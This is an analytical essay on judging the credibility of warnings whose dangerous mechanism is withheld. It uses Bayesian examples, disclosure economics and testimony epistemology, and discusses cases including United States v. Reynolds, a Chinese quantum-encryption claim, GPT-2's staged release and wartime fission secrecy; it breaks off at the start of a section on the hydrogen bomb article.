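A second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if that expert had some chance of noticing an error the first one made. They might run an independent experiment or look for problems in the first expert's reasoning, but both are difficult when the mechanism is secret. Colleagues who know only the conclusion, and believe it because they respect the claimant, are mostly repeating the claimant's judgment. Agreement from a few people who saw the full argument and were ready to reject it may therefore be better evidence than a long list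 of signatures.

Experts can show their credentials without revealing how a claimed risk works. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, in which the people who award them vouch that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. But they are only indirect evidence for a particular claim, because a generally competent expert can still make a mistake. It also matters which task the credentials are for. Arnon worked in California's programme for treating and preventing infant botulism, but his department later said that it did not typically identify agents that might be new or matter for national security.

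**Interests and biases.** Outsiders can often find out who pays a claimant without knowing anything about the mechanism. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who suspects bias in such a study can check its methods and data, but can't do the same for a withheld argument, so the suspicion has to count for more there.

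Withholding information or materials can benefit the person who does it. It makes bluffing easier, and a scientist who does not share a new strain has no competitors in studying it. Keim wrote that impeding competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives is unethical when public health is at stake. There is no good evidence that Arnon had such a motive. Leonard Smith, an army scientist and friend of Arnon's who had wanted the strain, thought Arnon had acted from conviction. But people who benefit from secrecy can sincerely overestimate the need for it.

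Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. In 2000 only an expert could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there can check by looking up. A person who often gets such predictions right probably has some special knowledge, even if the novice doesn't understand it.

Warnings of catastrophe are hard to score. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have listened and prevented the harm. A warning that gave a 10% probability may also have been right even though nothing happened. If the reasoning behind the warning is withheld, outsiders can't check afterwards whether the mechanism would have worked. They have to rely on the claimant's record on other questions, preferably similar ones that others could check. But someone who has spent a career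 on secret work may be excellent and have almost no public record.

### Who gets to see the argument

Even if the claimant shows the full argument to some people, those people are unlikely to be a random sample of experts. The claimant wants people who will take the danger seriously and keep the secret. A biologist who has publicly called the subject overblown may seem a risky choice, and may not want to spend months getting access to an argument they expect to be silly. Among those who see the argument, the ones who find it weak will tend to move on to other work, while the ones who find it strong will tend to stay and help choose whom to show it to next. Within a few years, most of the people who know the argument may believe it, regardless of its quality.

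One objection to restricted access is that it selects for people who are credulous and deferential. Goldman describes a related problem that affects whole fields. A research community that leaves out certain points of view may fail to gather some of the relevant evidence or to see why it matters. Researchers who compete for funding may also habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. A novice can't correct for either problem by asking more members of the same community.

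The reply is that insiders also know more. They have seen the mechanism, so their belief may rest on good evidence. The disbelief of an outsider who hasn't seen it is little evidence that it would fail. Presumably almost every flood engineer thinks floods are worth worrying about, partly because people who aren't interested in floods choose other careers, but that would be an odd reason to ignore flood engineers.

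Both points can be true, and their relative importance depends on how the insiders would have reacted to a bad argument. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a claimant shows the argument to ten people who already believed the conclusion, and that each had a 90% chance of accepting it whether or not it was sound. One would expect nine acceptances either way. Ten doubters would be far more useful if each had an 80% chance of accepting a sound argument and a 20% chance of accepting an unsound one. One would then expect about eight acceptances if the argument was sound and about two if it was not.

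It helps to ask insiders what they thought before they saw the argument, and how many people saw it and were not convinced. They can usually answer without revealing anything about the mechanism. If most of them started out sceptical and changed their minds, the charge of self-selection is much weaker. If they all believed the conclusion beforehand, their extra knowledge may still be real, but an outsider can hardly distinguish it from their prior opinions.

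The toxin H case partly supports both sides. The original insiders had the strain and the sequence but were still wrong about the antitoxin, while Rummel, with much less information, correctly suspected a hybrid. But he could not confirm this from outside, and the question was settled only when people who had not made the original claim got access to the strain.

### The chance that the argument is sound

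A listener who has gathered whatever evidence is available still has to turn it into a probability. Ord and his co-authors point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the expert's argument is sound*. The probability of the catastrophe itself also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

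P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

They apply this to arguments that something is safe. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

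With an alarming argument, doubt usually pulls the other way. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose that a claimant says a secret mechanism gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would be only 0.1% if the argument were unsound. A listener who thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as not gets

P(X) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0505,

or about 5%. If a review raises P(A) to 0.9, the result is

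P(X) = 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0901,

or about 9%.

The review could also have found problems and lowered P(A) to 0.1, which would have made the answer about 1%. A listener who thinks 9% and 1% are equally likely results should stay at 5%, their average, until the review happens. Withholding the argument keeps the listener at 5% when examining the evidence would move them to 9% or 1%, but it doesn't necessarily bias their estimate. This can be expensive. If a defence is worth building only when the risk is above 3%, the listener should pay for it now, even though half the time a review would have shown that it wasn't worth building.

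Where does a figure like 0.5 come from? Ord and his co-authors split soundness into three parts. The *theory* is the general background science, the *model* applies it to the case at hand, and the *calculations* work out what the model implies. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, and the model has to settle such things as which other planets to include. If errors in calculation are independent of the rest, then

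P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

Outsiders can often judge the theory behind a withheld argument because it is in textbooks, but the secret part is usually the model. A listener might give the theory a 0.95 probability of being right, the unseen model 0.6 and the unseen calculations 0.9, which makes P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, about 0.51. If reviewers could raise the last two figures to 0.96 and 0.99, P(A) would be about 0.90. Most of the improvement would come from the model, which is also where the Castle Bravo designers went wrong.

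These figures are guesses, and a listener who can't see the argument has little to base them on. They may not know whether it has three steps or thirty, or whether the claimant has several independent arguments for the same conclusion, which would make a fatal error less likely. If P(A) is between 0.05 and 0.95, the chance of catastrophe in the example ranges from about 0.6% to 9.5%. Even the lower figure would be alarming for a global catastrophe, which may be enough for the listener to decide that the claim deserves attention, but they need a precise estimate to decide how much to spend on it compared with other dangers.

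The other uncertain quantity, P(X | not A), can be easier for outsiders to estimate here than with a safety report. If a secret argument for some danger is worthless, the listener can still examine the public reasons for worrying about that danger. If those reasons already suggest a 2% risk instead of 0.1%, a listener who gives the secret argument only an even chance of being sound should put the risk at 6%.

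The claimant's 10% may be the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, or the claimant may already have lowered it to allow for possible mistakes in the argument. A listener who assumes the first when the claimant meant the second will discount the figure twice for the same doubt. The claimant can say which they mean without revealing anything about the mechanism.

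## Credibility: how far withholding should lower belief

When someone warns of a risk but withholds the mechanism, how far a listener should lower their belief depends on how often people with false claims withhold their mechanisms, compared with people whose claims are true. If people with false claims withhold more often, perhaps because people with good arguments usually want to show them, a listener who starts at 10% should end up below 10%. If both groups withhold equally often, the withholding only takes away evidence that could have supported the claim, and the listener should stay at 10%.

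### Withholding as evidence

Let T mean that the claim is true and W that the claimant withholds the mechanism. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

P(T | W) / P(not T | W) = (P(T) / P(not T)) × (P(W | T) / P(W | not T)).

The listener multiplies the earlier odds by the rate of withholding among true claimants, divided by the rate among false ones.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a listener gives a warning a 10% chance of being true before learning whether an explanation comes with it. If claimants with true warnings withhold the explanation in 50% of cases and those with false warnings do so in 10%, learning that it was withheld should raise the listener's odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%. If claimants with false warnings withhold in 30% of cases, the probability rises only to 16%. If they withhold in 50%, it stays at 10%, and if they withhold in 80%, it falls to about 6%.

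If people who are right and people who are wrong withhold their arguments equally often, withholding deprives outsiders of evidence but is not itself evidence against the claim. This would happen, for example, in a laboratory whose rules forbid all staff to publish certain details. Everyone there withholds, so an outsider learns nothing from it about who is right. By contrast, a company's refusal to show the safety tests for a toaster is evidence of bad results, because a company with good results would almost always show them.

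If withholding raises belief from 10% to 36% at those rates, publication alone must lower it. A listener who knows only that the claimant has published should drop from 10% to about 6%, because false claimants publish more often than true ones. Reading the argument may then move the listener to 95% or to nearly zero, whereas a listener who can't read it because it was withheld stays at 36%.

The 36% also depends on a generous assumption. Many people with false claims sincerely think they have found a way to cause a catastrophe, so they have the same reason for secrecy as someone who has. Suppose that three quarters of false claimants are sincere and withhold in 50% of cases, as true claimants do, while the other quarter are bluffing and always withhold because they have nothing to show. False claimants then withhold in 62.5% of cases, and belief falls to 8%. Withholding can raise belief only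 if sincere but mistaken people are more willing to publish than people who are right. This could be true, since many people with bad theories are eager to explain them at length, but the listener needs some reason to think it is true of the people making the claim.

It also matters what the claimant withholds. Listeners can often learn more from how a claimant responds to safe questions than from a refusal to answer a dangerous one, because a true claimant has a good reason to hide a dangerous recipe but little reason to hide how many people checked it. Suppose the listener's belief has reached 36%, and the claimant then also refuses to say how many people checked the recipe. If true claimants would refuse in 5% of cases and false ones in 25%, and these refusals are otherwise unrelated to the decision to hide the recipe, the odds fall by a factor of five and belief returns to 10%.

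### When silence means the worst

Economists have studied a similar problem in which a seller knows more than a buyer. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may put it on the label, give a minimum or leave the box unlabelled, but cannot lie.

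If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to print the true number. Suppose a box can hold at most 100 apples. A seller with 100 has a reason to say so, which means an unlabelled box could hold at most 99. A seller with 99 then has a reason to say so too, and so on down. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

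Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot misreport any of it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will conceal data only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as full disclosure would make it. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't overestimate quality on average. Since no product's estimate is lower than its data support, none can be higher either, and concealment gains the salesman nothing. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

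He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing piece is no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning applies to a claimant who has ten studies that would all be safe to publish but publishes only three, all supporting the claim. A reader should assume that the other seven support it no more strongly than the weakest of those three.

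Applied to warnings, unravelling would mean that a withheld argument is worthless, but it requires that the speaker can prove things without effort or expense, that the listener can verify the proof, and that the listener knows the speaker has the information. Grossman limits his result accordingly. He notes that a doctor would find it very hard to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers, since the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to make but hard for anyone to verify. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong assumption.

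### Costly proof and nothing to prove

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, such as the harm a firm could suffer if publishing good figures helped its competitors. Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarises the result that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold news must reach before a firm publishes it. Suppose, for example, that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that publishing costs 0.1. Firms above 0.2 publish, and buyers value the silent ones at their average, 0.1. A firm at exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 either way, because publishing earns it 0.2 and costs it 0.1. Buyers still mark a firm down for silence, but no longer to zero.

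The example is only partly like withholding a dangerous mechanism. Publishing costs every firm in the example the same amount, so firms with the best news still publish. With a risk argument, the harm from publishing falls mainly on the public and tends to be greatest when the argument is good, because a mechanism that works is more dangerous than one that doesn't. So the people with the best arguments may be the ones who stay silent.

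Silence is also easier to excuse if the speaker may have nothing to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not harm the firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether the manager has any information, just as buyers in Grossman's example might not know whether the seller has counted the apples. If half of all sellers haven't counted, and quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers expect a quality of about 0.41 from a silent seller. That is below the average of 0.5 because some silent sellers have counted and are hiding that they found few apples.

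An experienced engineer may have a strong feeling that a bridge is unsafe but be unable to write down an argument for it. A listener who hears "I can't explain" should not assume that the engineer is hiding a bad explanation. But having no explanation is different from having one that is too dangerous to share, and an honest claimant can say which is true.

People who withhold safe information sometimes reveal later that they had it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon 1988) describes a case in which investors learn bad news from another source and managers then publish information showing that things are not as bad as feared. The investors can infer that the managers had this information all along. Similarly, a claimant might say that nothing more can safely be released, then publish a table supporting the claim a week after a critic attacks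 it. Unless the critic had already published the dangerous part, the claimant could presumably have released the table earlier.

### A model of dangerous arguments

The following model, again only an illustration, combines unravelling with a real need for secrecy. Each claimant has an argument of strength *x*, the credibility a careful reader would give it after reading it in full. Strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arguments above 0.8 are too dangerous to publish, and their holders never publish them. Everyone else can publish but may instead falsely claim that their argument is too dangerous.

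Let *s* be the credibility that listeners give to a withheld argument. Claimants who can publish will do so if their argument is stronger than *s*, and will otherwise hide among the holders of dangerous arguments. The silent group therefore contains the weak claimants, who make up a share *s* of all claimants and have an average strength of *s*/2, and the holders of dangerous arguments, who make up a share of 0.2 and have an average strength of 0.9. If listeners judge the group correctly on average, then

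*s* = (*s*²/2 + 0.18) / (*s* + 0.2).

Multiplying out gives *s*² + 0.4*s* − 0.36 = 0, so *s* ≈ 0.43. About 68% of the silent claimants are bluffing. On average, listeners give silent claimants twice the credibility they deserve, but they give the holders of the strongest arguments about half of what they deserve.

Silence should therefore lower the strength listeners expect of an argument only slightly here, even though most silent claimants are bluffing. Listeners should expect a strength of 0.5 before they know whether a claimant will publish, and 0.43 if the claimant stays silent. The expected strength falls despite the silent group containing every argument above 0.8.

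The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Version of the model | Credibility of a withheld argument |
|---|---|
| No argument is too dangerous to publish | 0 |
| The strongest 1% are too dangerous | 0.13 |
| The strongest 5% are too dangerous | 0.27 |
| The strongest 20% are too dangerous | 0.43 |
| The same, but bluffing costs 0.3 | 0.50 |
| The same, but bluffing costs 0.9 | 0.90 |
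| 20% at every level of strength are too dangerous | 0.31 |

If no arguments are dangerous, the result is the same as Grossman's and Milgrom's. If dangerous arguments are rare, the few people who hold them lose much of their credibility, because listeners can't distinguish them from the many bluffers who also stay silent. In a field where almost nothing is too dangerous to publish, a listener should be much more sceptical of someone who claims an exception.

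The last row drops the assumption that stronger arguments are more dangerous to share. A weak argument can also contain something hazardous, such as a dangerous recipe attached to a poor estimate of how many people could follow it. If an argument's danger is unrelated to its strength, withholding it lowers the claimant's credibility more than it does under that assumption.

The penalties in the table are on the same scale as credibility, so a bluffer who expects to lose 0.3 withholds only if silence would gain more than that. A penalty of 0.3 raises the credibility of silence only from 0.43 to 0.50, which makes withholding exactly neutral. The improvement is small because a moderate penalty deters the strongest bluffers but not the weakest. If listeners catch only half of the bluffers, they must double the penalty for those they catch. They can't catch anyone unless somebody eventually sees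 the argument or tests one of its consequences.

A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but can see whether it breaks down. The seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdown, and in Grossman's model, buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full one. Someone who says that a lock has a secret flaw could likewise promise to pay for an independent test if the lock survives it. This is harder to do for catastrophes, because if a warranty paid out whenever no catastrophe happened, people whose warnings worked would have to pay. Someone warning of a catastrophe needs to bet on some smaller, observable consequence instead.

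The model's assumptions are only roughly true: claimants know how strong their arguments are and want only to persuade people, and readers judge published arguments correctly. In practice, overconfident people with weak arguments may publish and lose credibility, which leaves fewer weak arguments among those withheld. Others may sincerely believe that their weak arguments are strong and dangerous, and penalties for deliberate bluffing will not deter them. Claimants may also want to avoid public panic. The figure of 0.43 therefore can't serve as an estimate for any real warning, but the model shows that a listener can suspect that most withheld arguments are weak and still take them seriously as a group.

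### Taking someone's word for it

So far the listener has tried to work out what kind of person would withhold an argument. Philosophers disagree about whether people need to assess a speaker in this way before believing them.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that testimony deserves trust because experience shows that people usually report things accurately, and only to that extent. Thomas Reid thought that people trust one another by nature, and pointed out that children, who have the least experience, trust most readily. In 1993 Tyler Burge defended the view that people may accept what they are told unless there is a stronger reason not to. Elizabeth Fricker argued in 1994 that this view licenses gullibility, and that listeners should always watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or incompetent.

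If trust is the default, a warning isn't automatically doubtful because it omits how the harm would happen. People accept directions from strangers, for example, without asking how they know the way. But if trust needs independent grounds, an unexplained warning from a stranger gives very little reason for belief, and the listener has to look at the claimant's record, interests and access to evidence.

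In practice, the two positions differ less over warnings of catastrophe, because someone who trusts by default can still find ordinary reasons for doubt. The most important is usually that the event is unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a speaker is 100 times as likely to warn of it if the danger is real as if it isn't. Although this speaker is extremely reliable, the listener should think the warning has only about a 9% chance of being true. The same speaker could raise a claim's probability from 50% to about 99%. A listener can therefore trust a speaker a great deal and still think a particular claim is probably false.

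A stronger defence of withholding would deny that experts owe the public any explanation. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He says non-experts can learn from scientific institutions without seeing how they work, and that looking inside may mislead them. If people expect science to be tidier than it is, they may mistake ordinary disagreements and judgement calls for fraud and reject a true conclusion.

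*Lying increases trust in science* offers some support for the worry. It argues that transparency about good news raises trust while transparency about bad news lowers it, so the apparent way to preserve trust is to report only good news, even if that requires lying. The paper treats this as a serious problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that they no longer expect perfection.

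Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position. Moore (2018) objects to the attitude behind it and compares it with that of American doctors surveyed in 1961. About 90% of the doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that people worry a lot about the public's distrust of experts, but experts often distrust the public too.

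The comparison with doctors is only partly fair to someone who withholds a dangerous mechanism. The doctors kept information from patients for the patients' supposed good, while a person who hides a recipe for a weapon may trust nearly everyone in the audience and worry about one person in a million. But that worry can also be unsubstantiated, and the audience has even less chance to correct it than the patients had, since a patient could ask another doctor.

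John's argument also supports withheld claims less than it might seem to. Other scientists can check climate science, and other astronomers can check the distance to the sun, but other experts may never have seen a withheld mechanism. If a working institution has reviewed the withheld argument, the public may not need to see it. If none has, John's case against transparency does not make up for the missing scrutiny.

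A claimant can also be honest without being transparent. "I am leaving out the method because it is dangerous" is an honest statement if it is true. Listeners who can't check an argument depend especially heavily on the claimant's honesty, so permission to lie would make such statements much less useful. The reliable speaker from before always warns if the danger is real and does so in 1% of cases if it isn't. If this speaker is also willing to invent a danger for a good cause in another 5% of the cases where none exists, belief in the warning falls from about 9% to under 2%.

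### Belief and action

A listener who doubts a warning may still have good reason to act on it. People insure their houses against fire without believing that there will be a fire. If *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* its cost, then a simple rule is to take the precaution when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

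Suppose that a harm would cost £500 million, and that a £20 million precaution would prevent three quarters of it. The precaution is worth taking if *p* is above about 5%. Listeners who put *p* at 36% and 16% disagree about the warning, but both should pay for the precaution, and so should someone who stays at 10%. They need to settle how much the withholding matters only if it could take them below 5%.

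The rule treats losses as sums of money, which poorly describes a catastrophe that kills people. The case for precautions may be stronger when the harm is irreversible. But withholding the mechanism also makes *r* hard to estimate, which favours general precautions, such as better air filters, that may be worth having even if the warning is false.

One objection is that if a small probability of a large harm is enough to justify concessions, anyone could extract them with an unexplained threat by claiming a large enough harm. *Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue by Bostrom from 2009, gives an extreme version of this problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Whenever Pascal says that this is too unlikely, the mugger can offer more, until the tiny probability multiplied by the reward exceeds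 the value of the wallet.

Part of the answer is that *p* should not stay fixed as the stated harm grows. A bluffer can claim "billions of deaths" as easily as "thousands of deaths". If listeners respond more strongly to the larger number, bluffers will use it more often, so it should be less credible unless something besides the claimant's word supports it. That support can come from public evidence. Past pandemics show that a new disease could kill millions, so listeners don't have to take the scale entirely on trust when a biologist warns of one in secret.

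Concessions also affect how many people bluff, so a policy that makes sense for a single warning can defeat itself once people know about it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 warnings a year are true, and that true claimants withhold their arguments in 50% of cases and false claimants in 10%, as in the first example. Then 14 warnings have withheld arguments, and five of those are true, which gives the 36%. If a policy of paying for precautions attracts another 100 people who claim to be withholding an argument but have none, only five of 114 such warnings are true, or about 4%, and the £20 million precaution is no longer worth its cost.

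How much evidence a listener should want depends heavily on who benefits from the concession. A blackmailer controls the harm and collects the payment, but someone who gives a warning usually doesn't control the harm, and the listener can respond in ways that bring the claimant no money, power or prestige. If a claimant asks for better air filters in hospitals, the listener can buy them from somebody else. If the claimant asks for a large grant, or for a law that closes down competitors, a bluffer would have much more to gain, so the listener should want better evidence. Choosing a response that doesn't benefit the claimant removes the most obvious motive for bluffing, though some people bluff for attention or for a cause.

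The listener should also ask whether the precaution itself could cause harm. A second stranger could claim, also without explanation, that the filters will cause a worse disaster. If the listener has no reason to believe one stranger over the other, the two claims may roughly cancel out, leaving only the public evidence about air filters. An unexplained claim deserves weight only to the extent that there is reason to believe it over an equally unexplained claim in the opposite direction, such as the speaker's good record or an endorsement from someone who has seen the argument.

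Before taking expensive or irreversible measures, it is usually sensible to pay for a confidential examination of the argument, which costs far less than acting on a false warning and gives bluffers little to gain. A claimant who refuses every form of examination, however secure, is asking listeners to act on trust alone, which they may occasionally have to do in an emergency when there is no time to check. Following a general rule against large concessions to strangers will sometimes mean turning away a stranger who is right, and that loss has to be weighed against the many false claims a more generous rule would attract.

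## What past cases and experiments show about trusting withheld claims

People sometimes learn years later whether withheld details really were too dangerous to release, as claimed. The best-known cases involve an Air Force accident report, a supposed attack on encryption, an AI language model, early research on nuclear fission and a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and they turned out very differently. These cases are famous partly because they make good stories, so nobody can use them to calculate how often withheld claims are false.

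Counting only the withheld claims whose details later came out can give a misleading error rate. Suppose 100 people withhold their arguments and 80 of them are right. Details come out for 10 of the 20 who are wrong, because somebody sues or investigates them, but for only 4 of the 80 who are right. The public then hears about 14 claims, 10 of them false, and concludes that 71% of withheld claims are false, when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also go the other way, because a weapon that works may eventually be impossible to hide, while researchers who were wrong about a danger can quietly drop the subject.

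### An accident report that no judge read

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The Secretary of the Air Force refused and formally claimed privilege, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The Air Force said the report contained information about the plane's secret mission and the equipment on board, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

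The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report in private so that he could decide whether any of it was secret. The government refused, so he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed. In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It held that the government could claim the privilege without revealing "the very thing the privilege is designed to protect" (quoted in the ABA Journal). The Court also noted that the Air Force had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000 in total, without any judge having read the report.

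The Air Force declassified the accident report in 1996, and one of the victims' families obtained it a few years later. The report blamed mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, and the secret project had nothing to do with the crash. The families went back to the Supreme Court with a petition, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2004), which said that the Air Force had lied and that the report contained "nothing approaching" a military secret. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, likewise told Congress that the executive branch had misled the courts.

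The government denied the accusation in January 2004, and a federal appeals court ruled for it the following year. The court thought the Air Force could truthfully have meant that the report would reveal something about the B-29 itself, which was still in service in 1953. So no court has found that anyone lied. But if the trial judge had read the report, he could probably have removed anything sensitive and given the widows the evidence of negligence.

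An outsider in 1953 could have seen two reasons for suspicion without knowing what the report said. The government was the defendant, so it stood to lose money if the report showed negligence. It had also refused to let even a federal judge read the report in private, although a private reading would have given a foreign enemy no information.

### The attack on "military-grade encryption"

In October 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a team led by Wang Chao of Shanghai University claimed the first successful quantum attack on widely used encryption algorithms. The team had used a quantum computer made by D-Wave. Other outlets ran more alarming headlines, such as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists use quantum computers to crack military-grade encryption*, and quoted the researchers' phrase "real and substantial threat". According to CoinGeek, a digital currency news site,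 the team declined interviews because the research was sensitive.

The team had already published a paper on this result in the *Chinese Journal of Computers*, though a reader could easily have thought it was a dangerous result with its details withheld. The Express Tribune's *Chinese scientists can reportedly use quantum computer to hack military-grade encryption* (2024) gives the publication date as 30 September, while Security Boulevard's *Chinese Research Using Quantum System to Crack Encryption a ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2024) gives May, five months before the headlines. Either way, anyone who knew cryptography and could read Chinese could check the work.

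The published result was modest. RSA, a common encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, typically one with 2,048 binary digits. The team had factored a number with 22 binary digits. Such a number is smaller than 4.2 million, so a person with a calculator could factor it by trying about 300 primes. Factoring gets enormously harder as numbers get longer, so the result provides very little evidence that the team could factor the numbers RSA uses.

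The team also reported work on ciphers structured like AES, another common encryption standard. But The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Scientists Report Using Quantum Computer to Hack Military-grade Encryption* noted that the team had not cracked any specific passcodes and had acknowledged that the hardware was still underdeveloped. Some of the coverage contained mistakes that readers could have caught with a textbook. Tom's Hardware, for example, listed RSA among the ciphers built like AES, although the two work in completely different ways.

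Experts responded within days. By 18 October, Hemmadi (2024) had reported their view, in *No, Chinese scientists didn't use a quantum computer to break encryption*, that claims of a major breakthrough were far from accurate. Four days later, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems with a Quantum Computer* (2024) that the headline was untrue and that cryptography would be safe for a long time. He later recommended an explainer by the journalist Dan Goodin.

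This episode is better evidence for asking exactly what is secret than for disbelieving secret breakthroughs, the lesson people sometimes draw from it. The researchers declined interviews, which might have corrected the exaggeration, but their journal paper contained the evidence against the headlines. If they had withheld the paper as well, Schneier could still have called the claim very unlikely, but he could not have pointed to the 22-digit number.

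### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text) whose prose was unusually fluent for the time. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the largest version because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others or produce spam. Many news outlets said in headlines that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI was more hesitant in its announcement, saying it was not sure the decision was right and describing it as an experiment.

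The argument that the model was dangerous was public and easy to understand, since a spammer would want a machine that writes. But OpenAI withheld the trained model, its training data and the training code. Outsiders could therefore judge the general argument but could not measure how much this model would help a spammer. Some AI researchers complained that they had to take the most striking results on trust.

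OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the model delayed people with that much computing power by about six months.

With the final release in November, OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72, so withholding the full model any longer would have offered little protection.

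The concern about misuse had some basis. In October 2019, before the full release of GPT-2, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used a version of the model to submit about a thousand fake public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested later could not tell them from real ones. He then told the authorities and withdrew them. A less scrupulous person could have kept quiet, so finding "no strong evidence of misuse" does not establish that there was none.

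Nobody has traced a major harm to GPT-2 since its full release. Within a few years, much more capable models had replaced it, and people did use those for spam, fraud and propaganda. Critics remember the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. Defenders of OpenAI's decision reply that it had the right danger in mind and was practising caution before it was needed. Both could be right, since OpenAI's argument applied to fluent text generators in general and GPT-2 was an early and fairly weak one. But even if the false alarm was good practice, listeners who remember it have a reason to discount the next warning from the same source.

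### Physicists stop publishing

The fission research of 1939 and 1940 is the strongest historical example for secrecy. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, Leo Szilard urged other physicists not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway, in March and April 1939. Within days of the April paper, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about nuclear energy, and one group mentioned explosives.

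Szilard's attempt failed because it needed everyone's agreement, so a single group could break it. A more organised attempt in 1940 worked better. The American physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that received fission papers from journal editors and asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. Several of these papers came out after the war with their original submission dates, so their authors could still show who had been first and lost much less by staying silent.

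One withheld result was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found this, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish it. In 1941 a German group tested graphite that was less pure than they realised and got a discouraging result. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, because another German scientist had suspected impurities and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. But a published American result would have made the mistake harder to sustain.

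The physicists were right that the mechanism was real, as the bombings of 1945 proved. But unlike someone who issues a public warning, they mostly withheld information without saying so, and they explained the danger in full to the officials who could act on it.

The halt in publication also hinted at the secret work. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on uranium. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

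His inference from silence can be expressed as a change in probability. Suppose, for illustration, that he initially thought there was a 25% chance of a secret bomb project. If such a project would stop fission papers from appearing 90% of the time, and other causes would do so 10% of the time (many physicists had in fact left to work on radar), the odds rise from 1:3 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The silence was informative because fission had been such an active subject. One review counted nearly a hundred papers in the first year after the discovery, so a loss of interest would not normally explain their disappearance.

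Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, since Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb in 1941. But anyone who plans to withhold research silently still faces the problem that a competent reader can notice when a whole field stops publishing, even though one researcher who withholds one result leaves almost no trace.

### The hydrogen bomb article

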